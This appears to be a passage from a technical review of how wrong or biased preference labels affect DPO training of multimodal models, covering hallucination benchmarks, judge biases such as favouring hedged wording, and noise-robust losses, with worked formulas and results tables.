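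When the clusters are looser, the number of pairs needed to tolerate a flip rate ε grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)². The term is squared because the chance imbalance among N labels, as a share of N, shrinks only as 1/√N, so halving 1 − 2ε requires four times as many pairs. By this rule, labels with 20% flips require 2.8 times as many pairs as perfect labels, 33% flips require 8.7 times as many, and 40% flips require 25 times as many.

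If judges' errors were random, this rule implies that those errors alone would rarely justify paying for human labels. At the prices given earlier, a human comparison cost about 360 times as much as one of GPT-4V's labels for VLFeedback. If the human labels were perfect and 40% of GPT-4V's were flipped at random, the rule would call for 25 times as many AI labels, which would cost about a fourteenth as much as the human ones. The true saving would be smaller, because the rule gives a minimum number of pairs, the prices exclude the cost of generating responses, and VLFeedback's pairs share responses and so are not independent.

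Im and Li tested their predictions on Llama-3.1-8B with two sets of statements, one about a desire to remove safety precautions and the other about a willingness to make acausal trades (bargains between agents that cannot communicate). The model's internal representations of the two classes of statement were more than three times as far apart in the second set as in the first. As more labels were flipped, accuracy on the first set soon began to fall steadily, while accuracy on the second held up until a higher flip rate. Among the models tested, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B was best at separating the classes and tolerating flipped labels, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B was worst at both.

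Preference pairs for reducing hallucination may be among the more sensitive to random label flips. Two long descriptions by the same model probably have similar internal representations if they differ only in that one mentions a sink that isn't in the image, so matching the two responses in style may make training more sensitive to flips. However, *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that DPO deteriorated faster on the dataset whose preferred and rejected responses differed more, though in that work the chance of a flip depended on the pair.

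Most flip tests also start from labels that are already partly wrong. If a fraction a of the labels is wrong and researchers flip a fraction f of all labels at random, the new error rate is a + f − 2af, because some flips correct earlier mistakes. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) compares DPO with more noise-resistant losses after flipping up to 40% of the labels in two public datasets, including Anthropic's HH. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of HH's labels are already wrong. If 25% are, flipping 40% raises the error rate from 25% to 45%, rather than from 0% to 40%. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by treating one reward model's labels as correct in both training and testing.

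### What has been tested on multimodal models?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that flips a known share of preference labels at random, trains a multimodal model on them, and scores it on a hallucination benchmark. Recent work on flipped labels tends to use text-only models. In *PLC-DPO*, for example, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) used text models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 to test a loss designed to detect and reverse wrong labels.

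The closest multimodal test concerns continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another and should not forget the earlier ones. In *φ-DPO*, Truong, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on questions from five fields in turn. For each question, the preferred response was the reference answer, and the rejected response was a plausible but flawed answer that a language model wrote and people checked. The researchers then injected noise into these pairs and repeated the training. The table compares accuracy without injected noise and at the highest noise level, 15%.

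| Measure | No injected noise (%) | 15% noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | 85.7 | 83.1 |
| Medicine | 69.7 | 67.5 |
| Autonomous driving | 57.7 | 56.2 |
| Science | 61.6 | 60.4 |
| Finance | 95.3 | 94.5 |
| Average after all five tasks | 74.0 | 72.3 |
| Average right after learning each task | 74.3 | 73.4 |

The average after all five tasks fell by 1.7 points, partly because forgetting increased. The average drop on earlier tasks by the end of training grew from 0.4 to 1.3 points.

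The losses are small, but the experiment is weak evidence about flipped labels. Truong and colleagues describe the noise only as "controlled" and do not say whether they swapped the two responses. In the same passage, they discuss noise as imperfect or ambiguous rejected answers, which would be a milder problem than flipped labels. The model also trained directly on the reference answers, which probably limited the harm.

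The comparison doesn't include ordinary DPO trained with noise, so it can't show whether the new loss made the model more robust. Without injected noise, ordinary DPO averaged 71.7% after all five tasks, 2.3 points below the new method. Adding 15% noise to the new method's training removed about three quarters of that lead.

This loss might also cope poorly with flips, because it makes wrong labels count for more relative to right ones. It multiplies each pair's contribution by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model currently assigns to the given label and γ (now a setting of the loss) is 2. This is meant to stop common types of question from dominating training. But if the model is 80% sure of the right answer, a correct label has its loss multiplied by 0.04 and a flipped label by 0.64.

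All of these scores measure whether the model answers questions correctly, so even a clear result would not have shown how flipping labels affects hallucination. A model could keep nearly all of its accuracy on such questions and still invent more objects in long descriptions.

*Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) reports results on Object HalBench, but it hid extra captions that served as context during training and did not change the labels. For one of its methods, the share of responses with a hallucination rose from 2.5% to 9.6% when it hid 30% of the captions, and to 13.0% when it hid half. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reversed 10% of the comparisons at random and found only a small drop in quality, but it trained models that generate images from text.

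Existing results allow a rough estimate of how many flipped labels a model can tolerate before it hallucinates more. When Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.6 7B on VLFeedback, 5,000 pairs gave almost the same score on MMHALBench-Vision as the full set of 80,000. If this score depends only on how much information the labels carry, the full set could lose fifteen sixteenths of its information with almost no effect on the score. Under the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule, flipping 37.5% of the labels would cause that loss. The rule comes from a simplified theory and gives only the minimum amount of data needed to offset the noise, so the real tolerance is probably lower. A direct test would flip 30,000 of the 80,000 labels at random, train the same model again and measure both its hallucination rate and its object coverage.

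## How do the real errors of judges change the trained model?

A judge's mistakes may cluster on certain objects or favour certain wording, and random flips do not reproduce these patterns. To measure the effect of real mistakes, Yu, Zhang and colleagues labelled training pairs in several ways, had people check how often they agreed with each set of labels, and then trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on each set. The table gives the results on Object HalBench and AMBER's yes/no questions.

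| Judge and method | Human agreement (%) | Responses with a hallucination (%) | AMBER accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 54.5 | 73.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, claim by claim | 96.7 | 20.6 | 80.5 |
| OmniLMM 12B, claim by claim | 90.0 | 33.0 | 75.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, whole responses | 66.7 | 53.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4V, whole responses (VLFeedback) | 92.3 | 37.9 | 72.8 |

Among the three sets that LLaVA-NeXT and OmniLMM labelled, models trained on sets with higher agreement hallucinated less. OmniLMM, the smaller judge, hallucinated in 19.4% of its own responses on Object HalBench, compared with 12.6% for LLaVA-NeXT. A trained model can still hallucinate less than the judge that labelled its responses. LLaVA 1.5 7B reached 10.5% after all four rounds of training in the main experiment.

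GPT-4V's labels do not fit the pattern. People agreed with them slightly more often than with OmniLMM's, yet the model trained on them hallucinated more. The difference in hallucination is only about 15 responses out of 300 and could be due to chance. It is much larger when GPT-4V's labels are compared with LLaVA-NeXT's claim-by-claim labels. Agreement with GPT-4V's labels was only 4.4 points lower, but the model trained on them hallucinated almost twice as often.

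### Why agreement does not predict the result

In VLFeedback, GPT-4V rated responses from 12 models, while the other judges labelled LLaVA's own responses. VLFeedback's pairs therefore contain more differences in style and fewer of the mistakes that LLaVA 1.5 makes. GPT-4V also scored helpfulness and ethics, so some of its labels could be reasonable without training the model to hallucinate less.

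Agreement is also measured only on the pairs that a judge produces. If a judge misses a hallucinated sink and the two responses tie, they form no pair. People who check the finished labels then find nothing wrong, but the model learns nothing about the sink. A judge that misses many hallucinations can therefore have high agreement and still provide poor training data. This may be one reason why OmniLMM's labels helped less.

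The agreement figures are also not comparable with the flip rates in the previous section. People counted as agreeing with a label if the preferred response was at least as good as the rejected one, so every pair of equally good responses counted in the judge's favour. The calculations for random flips assume that one response in each pair is truly better. If a share t of the pairs are ties, the flip rate among the other pairs is

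flip rate = (1 − agreement) / (1 − t)

If a third of the pairs were ties, agreement of 96.7%, 90.0% and 66.7% would mean flip rates of 5%, 15% and 50%. LLaVA-NeXT's labels for whole responses would then be no better than chance, which would explain why training on them barely changed the hallucination rate and left AMBER accuracy at 73.5%.

The difference between LLaVA-NeXT and OmniLMM as judges is harder to explain by random errors. Hallucination fell by 33.9 points with LLaVA-NeXT but only 21.5 with OmniLMM, so more than a third of the improvement was lost. In one of the text-only tests described earlier, a model kept 90% of its improvement when 30% of its labels were flipped at random. The tasks and measures differ, but OmniLMM's errors may have done more harm than random errors would have.

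Each human check may also have covered as few as 30 pairs, since 96.7%, 90.0% and 66.7% match 29, 27 and 20 out of 30. If so, OmniLMM's labels failed the check on only two more pairs than LLaVA-NeXT's.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues also compared labels based on the number of rejected claims with labels based on the percentage of claims rejected. People agreed with 96.7% of the count-based labels and 83.3% of the percentage-based ones. On MHumanEval, the model trained on count-based labels hallucinated in 41.8% of its responses, and the model trained on percentage-based labels did so in 53.4%.

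On Object HalBench, however, labels with 83.3% agreement led to less hallucination in this test (27.1%) than labels with 90.0% agreement did in the other (33.0%). Labels with 96.7% agreement led to 13.3% in this test and 20.6% in the other. The training set-up evidently matters too, so agreement is useful only for comparing judges within one experiment.

### One set of responses, several labelling rules

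In November 2026, Liang and colleagues published a comparison that varies only the labelling rule. For each VLFeedback prompt, they drew two of the existing responses at random and used each rule to choose the preferred one, so the pairs were the same for every rule. They also kept the DPO settings the same. The batch size and number of steps imply about 10,000 pairs.

One rule used GPT-4V's original ratings, another used CLIP similarity, and a third combined CLIP similarity with the probability that a multimodal model gives to each response. Two more used a multimodal model's internal features. The table gives the share of Object HalBench responses with a hallucinated object, followed by object coverage on AMBER, both in percent.

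| Labelling rule | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 52.7 / 51.8 | 50.7 / 51.8 | 27.0 / 71.2 |
| GPT-4V ratings | 43.7 / 54.3 | 41.3 / 54.8 | 30.3 / 71.2 |
| CLIP similarity | 42.3 / 55.3 | 45.7 / 55.5 | 26.7 / 72.3 |
| CLIP and model probabilities | 51.3 / 53.5 | 46.7 / 53.6 | 30.3 / 71.1 |
| Ordinary internal features | 59.3 / 54.1 | 51.0 / 53.6 | 28.7 / 70.2 |
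| Internal features shared by image and text | 18.7 / 48.0 | 26.7 / 49.6 | 21.0 / 72.5 |

GPT-4V's labels did about as well as CLIP's, with a gap of at most five points on each of the three models. Both sets of labels helped the LLaVA models without reducing coverage.

Training InternVL3-8B on GPT-4V's labels seems to have made it hallucinate slightly more. The rise from 27.0% to 30.3% is only ten responses out of 300 and could be chance, but the rate also rose on MSCOCO descriptions (from 34.4% to 38.0%) and on AMBER (from 62.4% to 63.2%). InternVL3 is newer than LLaVA and, before this training, hallucinated about half as often on Object HalBench, so it may have had little to learn from responses written by models from 2023.

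The last rule reduced hallucination the most on all three models. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it cut the rate to 18.7%, less than half the rate with labels from GPT-4V or CLIP.

### How the internal score works

A multimodal model represents each image or text token as a vector of several thousand numbers. Liang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors from the middle layer. This small network rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the dictionary has 20,480 features, of which at most 64 are active for any token. Some features respond to recognisable concepts, such as zebras or double-decker buses.

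The researchers reserved 30% of the features for image tokens and 30% for text tokens, and let both kinds use the remaining 40%. An extra term in the training loss encourages each shared feature to respond to the same concept in images and text. The score of a response is

score = shared features active in both the response and the image ÷ shared features active in the response

Suppose the table response from the kitchen example activates ten shared features and the photograph activates nine of them, giving the response a score of 0.9. If the sink response also activates ten, but the photograph activates only seven of those, the sink response scores 0.7 and the table response is preferred. A phrase such as "appears to be" should mostly activate text-only features, which don't affect the score.

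Keeping wording out of the score seems to reduce hallucination. In a separate experiment, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote its own candidate responses. Its hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 23.0% with the full method and 42.3% without the image-only and text-only features.

### Did the model just learn to say less?

The internal score favoured the shorter response in 76% of the VLFeedback pairs, where the responses typically differed in length by 52%. Liang and colleagues explain that the responses with fewer invented objects often came from models that wrote less. Training on these labels lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's coverage from 51.8% to 48.0%, whereas training on GPT-4V's labels raised it to 54.3%.

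They compared the two trained models on the 442 AMBER images for which both mentioned exactly the same real objects, to separate accuracy from coverage. The model trained on GPT-4V's labels invented an object in 31.7% of these descriptions, and the model trained on the internal score did so in 15.8%. Naming fewer real objects therefore doesn't explain the difference. But the descriptions can still differ in length, and a longer one has more room for invented objects.

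The experiment with the models' own responses gives better evidence, because the typical difference in length within a pair was only 14%. Ranking by the internal score still put the shorter response first in 59% of pairs, but coverage was no lower than with an AI judge's labels. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 23.0% with the internal score and 42.3% with the AI judge, while coverage was 51.0% and 50.8%. For InternVL3-8B, the hallucination rates were 19.3% and 29.3%.

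On AMBER, the internal score gave LLaVA-1.5-7B an advantage of 15.5 points with VLFeedback's responses and 4.9 points with the model's own responses. Some of the 15.5-point advantage probably came from the model learning to write shorter descriptions.

Liang and colleagues also tested the labels directly. They took over 2,000 captions without hallucinations and replaced one object in each with one that was not in the image, keeping the length and style the same. An AI judge preferred the true caption in 81.6% of pairs when the new object was random and in 79.3% when it was plausible, such as a knife in place of a fork. The internal score based on LLaVA-1.5-7B was more accurate, at 94.3% and 88.4%, but plausible objects reduced its accuracy more.

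### How fair is the comparison with GPT-4V?

The study compares a 2026 method with GPT-4V, which produced its VLFeedback ratings in 2023. Newer models have done much better than GPT-4V's successor, GPT-4o, in tests of judging, so one of them might have labelled the same responses more accurately.

Ties also put GPT-4V at a disadvantage. When two responses had the same score, Liang and colleagues chose the preferred one at random. VLFeedback's size implies that GPT-4V's average ratings tied in about a fifth of all possible pairs. Scores such as CLIP's have many more possible values and should tie less often. If a fifth of the labels were random, about 10% of all labels would be wrong. That is too little random error to explain a 25-point gap on Object HalBench.

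The internal score has been shown to work only on objects. All three tests in the study count invented objects, and the researchers left errors about attributes and relations to future work. They also left out MMHal-Bench, which covers more kinds of error, because its AI grader might reward an answer's wording.

### From a judge's preference to a model's habit

The same study traces how one systematic error by judges affects their labels and then a model trained on those labels. Liang and colleagues began with 96 answers that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave on MMHal-Bench. They used a program to reword the answers without changing which objects or attributes were mentioned. The program changed "there is" to "there appears to be", added an opening phrase ("Based on the visual information in the image"), and ended each answer with an uninformative sentence about how clear the image was. Three recent models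 then graded both versions from 0 to 6.

| Judge | Score, original | Score, rewritten | Answers marked as hallucinations, original | Answers marked as hallucinations, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 | 54 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 60 | 59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 61 | 58 |

All three scores rose by a statistically significant amount. Sun and colleagues' method raised their 7B model's score on this benchmark by only 0.3, so an increase of 0.2 is not small. The number of answers marked as hallucinations changed much less.

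The experiment cannot separate the effect of hedging from that of the added sentences. Some of the extra credit may also be fair, since "there appears to be a sink" is a weaker claim than "there is a sink" when there is no sink. MMHal-Bench's standard prompts leave out the image, so a judge given the image might score answers differently.

GPT-4V's labels in VLFeedback also favour hedging, with 1.48 times as many hedges in preferred responses as in rejected ones. At least one hedge appeared in 60.6% of preferred responses and 55.5% of rejected ones, so the difference came mainly from how often a response hedged, rather than whether it hedged at all. When the internal score was used to label the responses, the ratio of hedges in preferred to rejected responses was 1.02.

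This ratio does not prove that GPT-4V favored responses because they hedged. GPT-4V rated its own responses highest. If they hedge more than the other models' responses and are also more accurate, hedging would correlate with quality even with perfect labels, and DPO would still teach the model to hedge.

After training on GPT-4V's labels, LLaVA-1.5-7B hedged more on all three benchmarks and 2.3 times as often overall. On AMBER, the average number of hedges per description rose from 1.4 to 3.1. On MMHal-Bench, the share of answers with a hedge rose from 11% to 55%. Longer responses may account for part of the increase, and counting hedges in a model trained on the internal score would help show how much.

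AMBER's generative part and Object HalBench don't reward hedging, because they count the word "sink" regardless of the words around it. A judge-graded test such as MMHal-Bench might reward it, so the trained model could score higher there than on AMBER for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

### Why more data doesn't remove a systematic error

Suppose each pair has one accurate response and one that invents an object. One of the two hedges, and it is equally likely to be either. A careless judge picks the false response in a random 20% of pairs. A biased judge is always right when the accurate response hedges, but picks the false response in 40% of the pairs where the false response hedges. Both judges have a flip rate of 20%.

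Both judges favour the accurate response over the false one in 80% of their labels, a lead of 60 percentage points. The careless judge favours the hedged response half the time, apart from a chance imbalance of about √N among N labels, while the biased judge favours it 70% of the time.

| Number of pairs | Careless judge: typical chance lead for either style | Biased judge: expected lead for hedged responses |
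|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 labels (10%) | 40 labels (40%) |
| 10,000 | 100 labels (1%) | 4,000 labels (40%) |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 labels (0.1%) | 400,000 labels (40%) |

With more data, the careless judge's accidental preference becomes too small to matter. But the biased judge's preference for hedging stays two thirds as strong as its preference for accuracy, and the evidence for it becomes more consistent. A model trained on the biased judge's labels would learn to be more accurate and to hedge more.

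### Random and length-dependent flips in text models

Experiments on text-only models have compared the two kinds of error. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on Anthropic's HH dataset. In some runs they flipped labels at random, and in others they flipped labels to favour shorter responses. The table gives the share of test pairs for which the trained model favoured the better response, where guessing would score 50%. It includes Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO designed to tolerate wrong labels.

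| Labels flipped | DPO, random (%) | DPO, by length (%) | Dr. DPO, random (%) | Dr. DPO, by length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 62.1 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 49.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 48.3 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.9 |

Flipping 10% of the labels by length harmed ordinary DPO more than flipping 40% at random. The harm did not grow steadily beyond 10%, which suggests either that the model learned the length rule as soon as enough labels supported it, or that results vary a lot between runs.

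Dr. DPO worked well with random flips, but with 20% or more length-dependent flips its accuracy fell below 50%, so it favoured the worse response more often than the better one. Methods of this kind give less weight to labels that contradict what the model has learned. Once a model has learned that shorter is better, many of those labels are correct, which probably explains why accuracy fell so far.

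### Flips that depend on other features

*One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) calls label errors "content-aware" noise when they follow a feature such as length or harmfulness. Errors can also depend on content without favouring one kind of response. *When Human Preferences Flip* used a formula to calculate a flip probability for each pair from its average length, difference in length and similar features, then flipped the label of every pair above a threshold. This concentrated the wrong labels in certain kinds of pair, but the formula had no built-in bias towards longer or shorter responses because it gave the same result whichever response was preferred.

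The researchers trained Pythia-1B on two datasets. In one of them, HH_Golden, preferred and rejected responses differ greatly. Flipping 10% of its labels this way reduced DPO's accuracy on clean test pairs only from 98.9% to 93.5%, but the trained model's win rate against the model from before training, as judged by DeepSeek-V3, fell from 87.0% to 34.1%. Accuracy on test pairs can therefore miss most of the damage, since the model still ranked most pairs correctly but wrote worse responses than before training.

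On UltraFeedback, the other dataset, accuracy fell steadily from 68.2% without added flips to 51.9% with 40% of labels flipped. The win rate fell from 67.0% to 56.4% with 20% flipped, then rose to 64.4% with 40%. Results also differed between larger models. With 20% flipped, Llama-3.1-8B won 62.9% of comparisons with its earlier version, while Mistral-7B won 45.8%. These experiments did not include random flips at the same rates, so they cannot show how much of the harm came from concentrating the errors.

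*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) suggests that label errors that depend on a response's features matter most when those features have a skewed distribution. It compares the relative importance a model learns to give different features with their true relative importance. Label flips that depended on the features distorted this relative importance when the distribution was skewed. When it was normal, they left the relative importance intact, as random flips did. Hedging is probably skewed, since many responses contain no hedges and a few contain several.

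Errors on close comparisons may be less serious. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) trained models with labels marking which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference. Uniform flips of these labels lowered the trained models' win rates, but the method was robust to flips concentrated on pairs of similar strength.

Gao and colleagues found that, for ordinary preference labels, errors on close comparisons were about as harmful as random errors. None of the noise types they tested depended on a feature such as length, so this result does not conflict with the finding that length-dependent label flips are much more harmful.

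None of these text experiments measured hallucination, but the same reasoning applies to a judge that accepts plausible objects that aren't in the image. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 training pairs differ only in whether the response invents a sink, and the judge prefers the invented sink in 160 of them. These errors add 1.6 percentage points to the flip rate. If they were spread randomly across the dataset, only about three of the 200 sink labels would be wrong, but here the labels favour inventing a sink by 160 to 40. Correct labels about other objects might still teach the model to check the image before it mentions a sink, but another 10,000 pairs from the same judge would add about 160 more labels that favour inventing one.

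## What reduces the damage from wrong labels?

Some methods change the DPO loss so that wrong labels do less harm, and others look for wrong labels and correct them. Most were designed for random errors, and nearly all tests of the loss changes used text-only models.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Let ℓ(w,l) be the DPO loss for a pair with its given label, and ℓ(l,w) the loss for the same pair with the label reversed. Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023 as conservative DPO (cDPO), trains on a mixture of the two:

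(1 − ε) ℓ(w,l) + ε ℓ(l,w)

Label smoothing treats each label as only 1 − ε certain. At ε = 0.2, the gradient from a pair falls to zero when its margin reaches 1.39, so training does less to make the model memorise individual labels, including wrong ones. But smoothing also adds to the noise already in the data. If 20% of the labels are wrong and ε = 0.2, the average effect is the same as a 32% flip rate (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8).

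Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it. Their robust DPO (rDPO) uses

[(1 − ε) ℓ(w,l) − ε ℓ(l,w)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, this equals the ordinary DPO loss with correct labels. To check, let y₁ be the better response and y₂ the worse one. The label is right with probability 1 − ε, which gives the first line below, and wrong with probability ε, which gives the second:

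(1 − ε) × [(1 − ε) ℓ(y₁,y₂) − ε ℓ(y₂,y₁)] / (1 − 2ε)

ε × [(1 − ε) ℓ(y₂,y₁) − ε ℓ(y₁,y₂)] / (1 − 2ε)

When we add the lines, the two ℓ(y₂,y₁) terms cancel. The coefficients of ℓ(y₁,y₂) add up to (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, so the fraction reduces to ℓ(y₁,y₂). In the kitchen example, the loss after the small update was 0.673 with the right label and 0.714 with the wrong one. With ε at 0.2, rDPO changes these to 0.660 and 0.727. Their weighted average, 0.8 × 0.660 + 0.2 × 0.727, is 0.673, which equals the original loss with the right label.

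The correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to every label's pull on the model, without identifying which labels are wrong. At ε = 0.2, the pull at the start of training rises from 0.5 to 0.83. The minority of wrong labels cancels part of this, so the average pull returns to 0.5, its value without flipped labels, but individual updates vary more. A label's pull also never falls to zero, so a model that trains long enough to memorise individual pairs will keep moving towards the wrong labels too.

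Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the learned parameters is at most of order (1/(1 − 2ε))√(d/n), where ε is the flip rate, n the number of pairs and d the number of parameters. To keep this limit the same as with no flipped labels, training needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, which is 1.6 times at a flip rate of 0.1 and 25 times at 0.4. Im and Li's theory gave the same factor as a minimum, so a better loss probably can't remove the need for more pairs. The proof assumes a known flip rate, varied responses and a much simpler model than a neural network. For neural networks, part of the error limit remains no matter how many pairs there are.

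One test trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier rated the results from 0 to 1. Ordinary DPO averaged 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and rDPO 0.99, the same as DPO with correct labels. By the rule above, these pairs were equivalent to about 400 correctly labelled ones, which was evidently enough for such an easy task. The flip rate in real data is unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of ε on Anthropic's HH dataset and got the best results with 0.1.

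### Giving doubtful pairs less weight

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced Dr. DPO, which doesn't need a flip rate. Its loss is

−β′ log( average of exp(−ℓ/β′) over all pairs )

This gives each pair a weight proportional to exp(−ℓ/β′). At the default β′ of 1, the weight is proportional to the probability that the model assigns to the given label. If one pair has a loss of 0.1 and another a loss of 1.0, their weights are 1.42 and 0.58, whereas ordinary DPO would give both a weight of 1. With β′ at 0.1, the weights are almost exactly 2 and 0. All pairs have the same loss before training, so the method weights them equally until the model has learned something from them.

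Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH with labels flipped at random. The table shows the share of test pairs in which each model favoured the response labelled as better.

| Labels flipped | DPO (%) | rDPO (%) | Dr. DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 62.7 | 65.4 |
| 20% | 61.3 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 60.6 | 62.7 |
| 40% | 55.2 | 57.1 | 58.8 |

Dr. DPO was the most accurate method at every noise level, but its accuracy fell by 7.4 points between no added flips and 40%, nearly as much as ordinary DPO's 8.4. Most of its lead was present without added flips, and Wu and colleagues attribute that lead to wrong labels already in HH. Label smoothing barely changed accuracy and lowered the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those in the dataset. Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.7% without added flips to 61.7% with 40%.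 Wrong labels should not improve a model, so these win rates evidently vary for other reasons.

PLC-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, can also reverse a label. For each pair, it computes z, the number of standard deviations the margin lies above or below the recent average. It then divides the pair's weight among three possibilities: the label is right, it is reversed, or the responses are tied. When the method's settings are all 1, these shares are proportional to e^z, e^−z and e^−|z|. A pair with z = −2 gets 2%, 96% and 2%, so training mostly pushes it in the opposite direction to its label. The tie share pushes the margin towards zero. Training starts with ordinary DPO and gradually introduces the corrections, mainly for pairs where one possibility dominates.

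In one test, Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with some labels flipped, then used a reward model to compare its answers with those of an ordinary DPO model trained without added flips. With 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO won 62% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 34% and rDPO 27%. The test has only 80 questions, so each figure is uncertain by about ten points, but PLC-DPO's lead is larger than that. In a separate test without added flips, the full PLC-DPO method had an average win rate of 59.0% against DPO. The rate fell to 51.6% without the option to reverse labels, and to 48.9% without the safeguards that introduce corrections gradually and mainly for clear cases.

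The method's average share for "reversed" was also far higher than the share of labels the experimenters flipped. It was 27% when they flipped 5% and 47% when they flipped 30%. Some of the original labels were probably wrong, but a simpler reason is that the method compares each pair with the average, so many pairs have a negative z even if every label is right.

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, train a small network to weight each preference pair. Its inputs are the difference and the sum of the two responses' implied rewards. To train it without trusted labels, they reword prompts by translating them into Chinese and back into English. Rewording a prompt should not change which response is better, so the network learns weights that make the model's preferences agree across both wordings.

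In tests on Llama-2-7B with 20% of the labels flipped in a summarising task, the network gave unflipped pairs an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. With 40% flipped in HH, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely separated the two groups. GPT-5.1 chose the resulting summaries over those of ordinary DPO in about 61% of comparisons at flip rates of 20%, 30% and 40%. The figures for Dr. DPO were 55%, 61% and 50%. Training the network on clean labels instead gave 53%, 62% and 63%, which was not clearly better.

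### What these methods do with a biased judge

All of these experiments flipped labels at random. By contrast, the biased judge from the previous section is always right when the accurate response hedges but wrong in 40% of the pairs where the false response hedges. Its overall flip rate is 20%. Without correction, the initial pull towards the accurate response has its full strength of 1 in the first kind of pair and a strength of 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 in the second.

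With ε at 0.2, rDPO divides both strengths by 0.6, which gives 1.67 and 0.33. They now average 1, as intended, but the pull is still five times as strong on pairs where accuracy and hedging coincide as on the others. The model therefore learns as much hedging relative to accuracy as it did before. Separate flip rates, 0 for the pairs where they coincide and 0.4 for the others, would bring both strengths to 1, but someone would first have to suspect hedging and measure both rates.

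Methods that rely on the model's own preferences can make a bias worse, as Dr. DPO did when Cho, Kim and Kim flipped labels based on length. The PLC-DPO paper acknowledges that the method's evidence may mislead when the model and its reference model share systematic errors. Translating the prompt wouldn't help, because a model that favours hedging will probably do so with both the original and the translated prompt.

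A measure of uncertainty from another source might work better. *TUR-DPO* (2026), also text-only, reports that judges sometimes reward fluent but weakly supported claims that people penalise, especially about rare entities, and that weighting pairs by uncertainty reduces the influence of such labels. In its human evaluation on 200 HH items, the win rate was 67.2%, compared with 64.7% for DPO, a difference of about five answers.

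It may be easier to keep a known bias out of the labels than to correct for it later. For example, claim-by-claim labels and internal-feature labels are both largely unaffected by hedging.

### Repairs tested on multimodal models

DA-DPO, from Qiu, Ning and colleagues, weights multimodal preference pairs by difficulty. The researchers found that models learn quickly from pairs with an obvious difference and much less from pairs with a subtle one. To estimate difficulty, they measure how much higher the preferred response's CLIP score is than the rejected one's, and how much more probable the preferred response is under LLaVA-1.5 7B. They rescale both gaps to between 0 and 1, average them with more weight on whichever predicts the labels better, and add 1. They then multiply the margin in the DPO loss by the result.

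Easy pairs therefore have a multiplier near 2 and hard pairs a multiplier near 1. Doubling the margin doubles a pair's influence on training at first, but that influence also fades sooner as the margin grows. Once the margin before doubling exceeds 0.88, an easy pair has less influence than a hard pair with the same margin, and training concentrates on the hard pairs.

DA-DPO does almost the opposite of Dr. DPO. When CLIP and LLaVA both score the rejected response higher, the label may be wrong, but DA-DPO treats the pair as hard and keeps training on it. Qiu, Ning and colleagues note that the pairs with the smallest score gaps include some whose rejected answer is correct.

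One LLaVA-1.5-7B model was trained on 10,000 VLFeedback pairs labelled by GPT-4V, and another on the 10,000 crowdworker comparisons from Sun and colleagues. The hallucination columns give the percentage of responses that contain a hallucination.

| Labels | Loss | AMBER | AMBER coverage (%) | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No preference training | 36.4 | 51.0 | 54.7 | 57 |
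| GPT-4V | DPO | 34.5 | 55.1 | 49.0 | 65 |
| GPT-4V | DA-DPO | 29.7 | 53.0 | 48.3 | 53 |
| Human | DPO | 33.7 | 50.8 | 58.3 | 57 |
| Human | DA-DPO | 27.6 | 50.7 | 48.0 | 59 |

On AMBER, DA-DPO reduced hallucination by five to six points with both human and GPT-4V labels, with little loss of coverage. Object HalBench results improved by ten points with human labels but hardly at all with GPT-4V labels, while MMHal-Bench results improved only with GPT-4V labels. Nobody deliberately flipped labels in these datasets, so the gains may have nothing to do with wrong labels.

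Weighting the pairs preserved more of the model's general ability than ordinary DPO or deleting easy pairs. On a set of 180,000 pairs made by weakening images and inserting errors, ordinary DPO lowered LLaVA's score on SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test about images, from 66.1 to 57.8. With DA-DPO, which weights the pairs, the score fell only to 64.8. Deleting the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of the pairs instead left it between 50 and 52.

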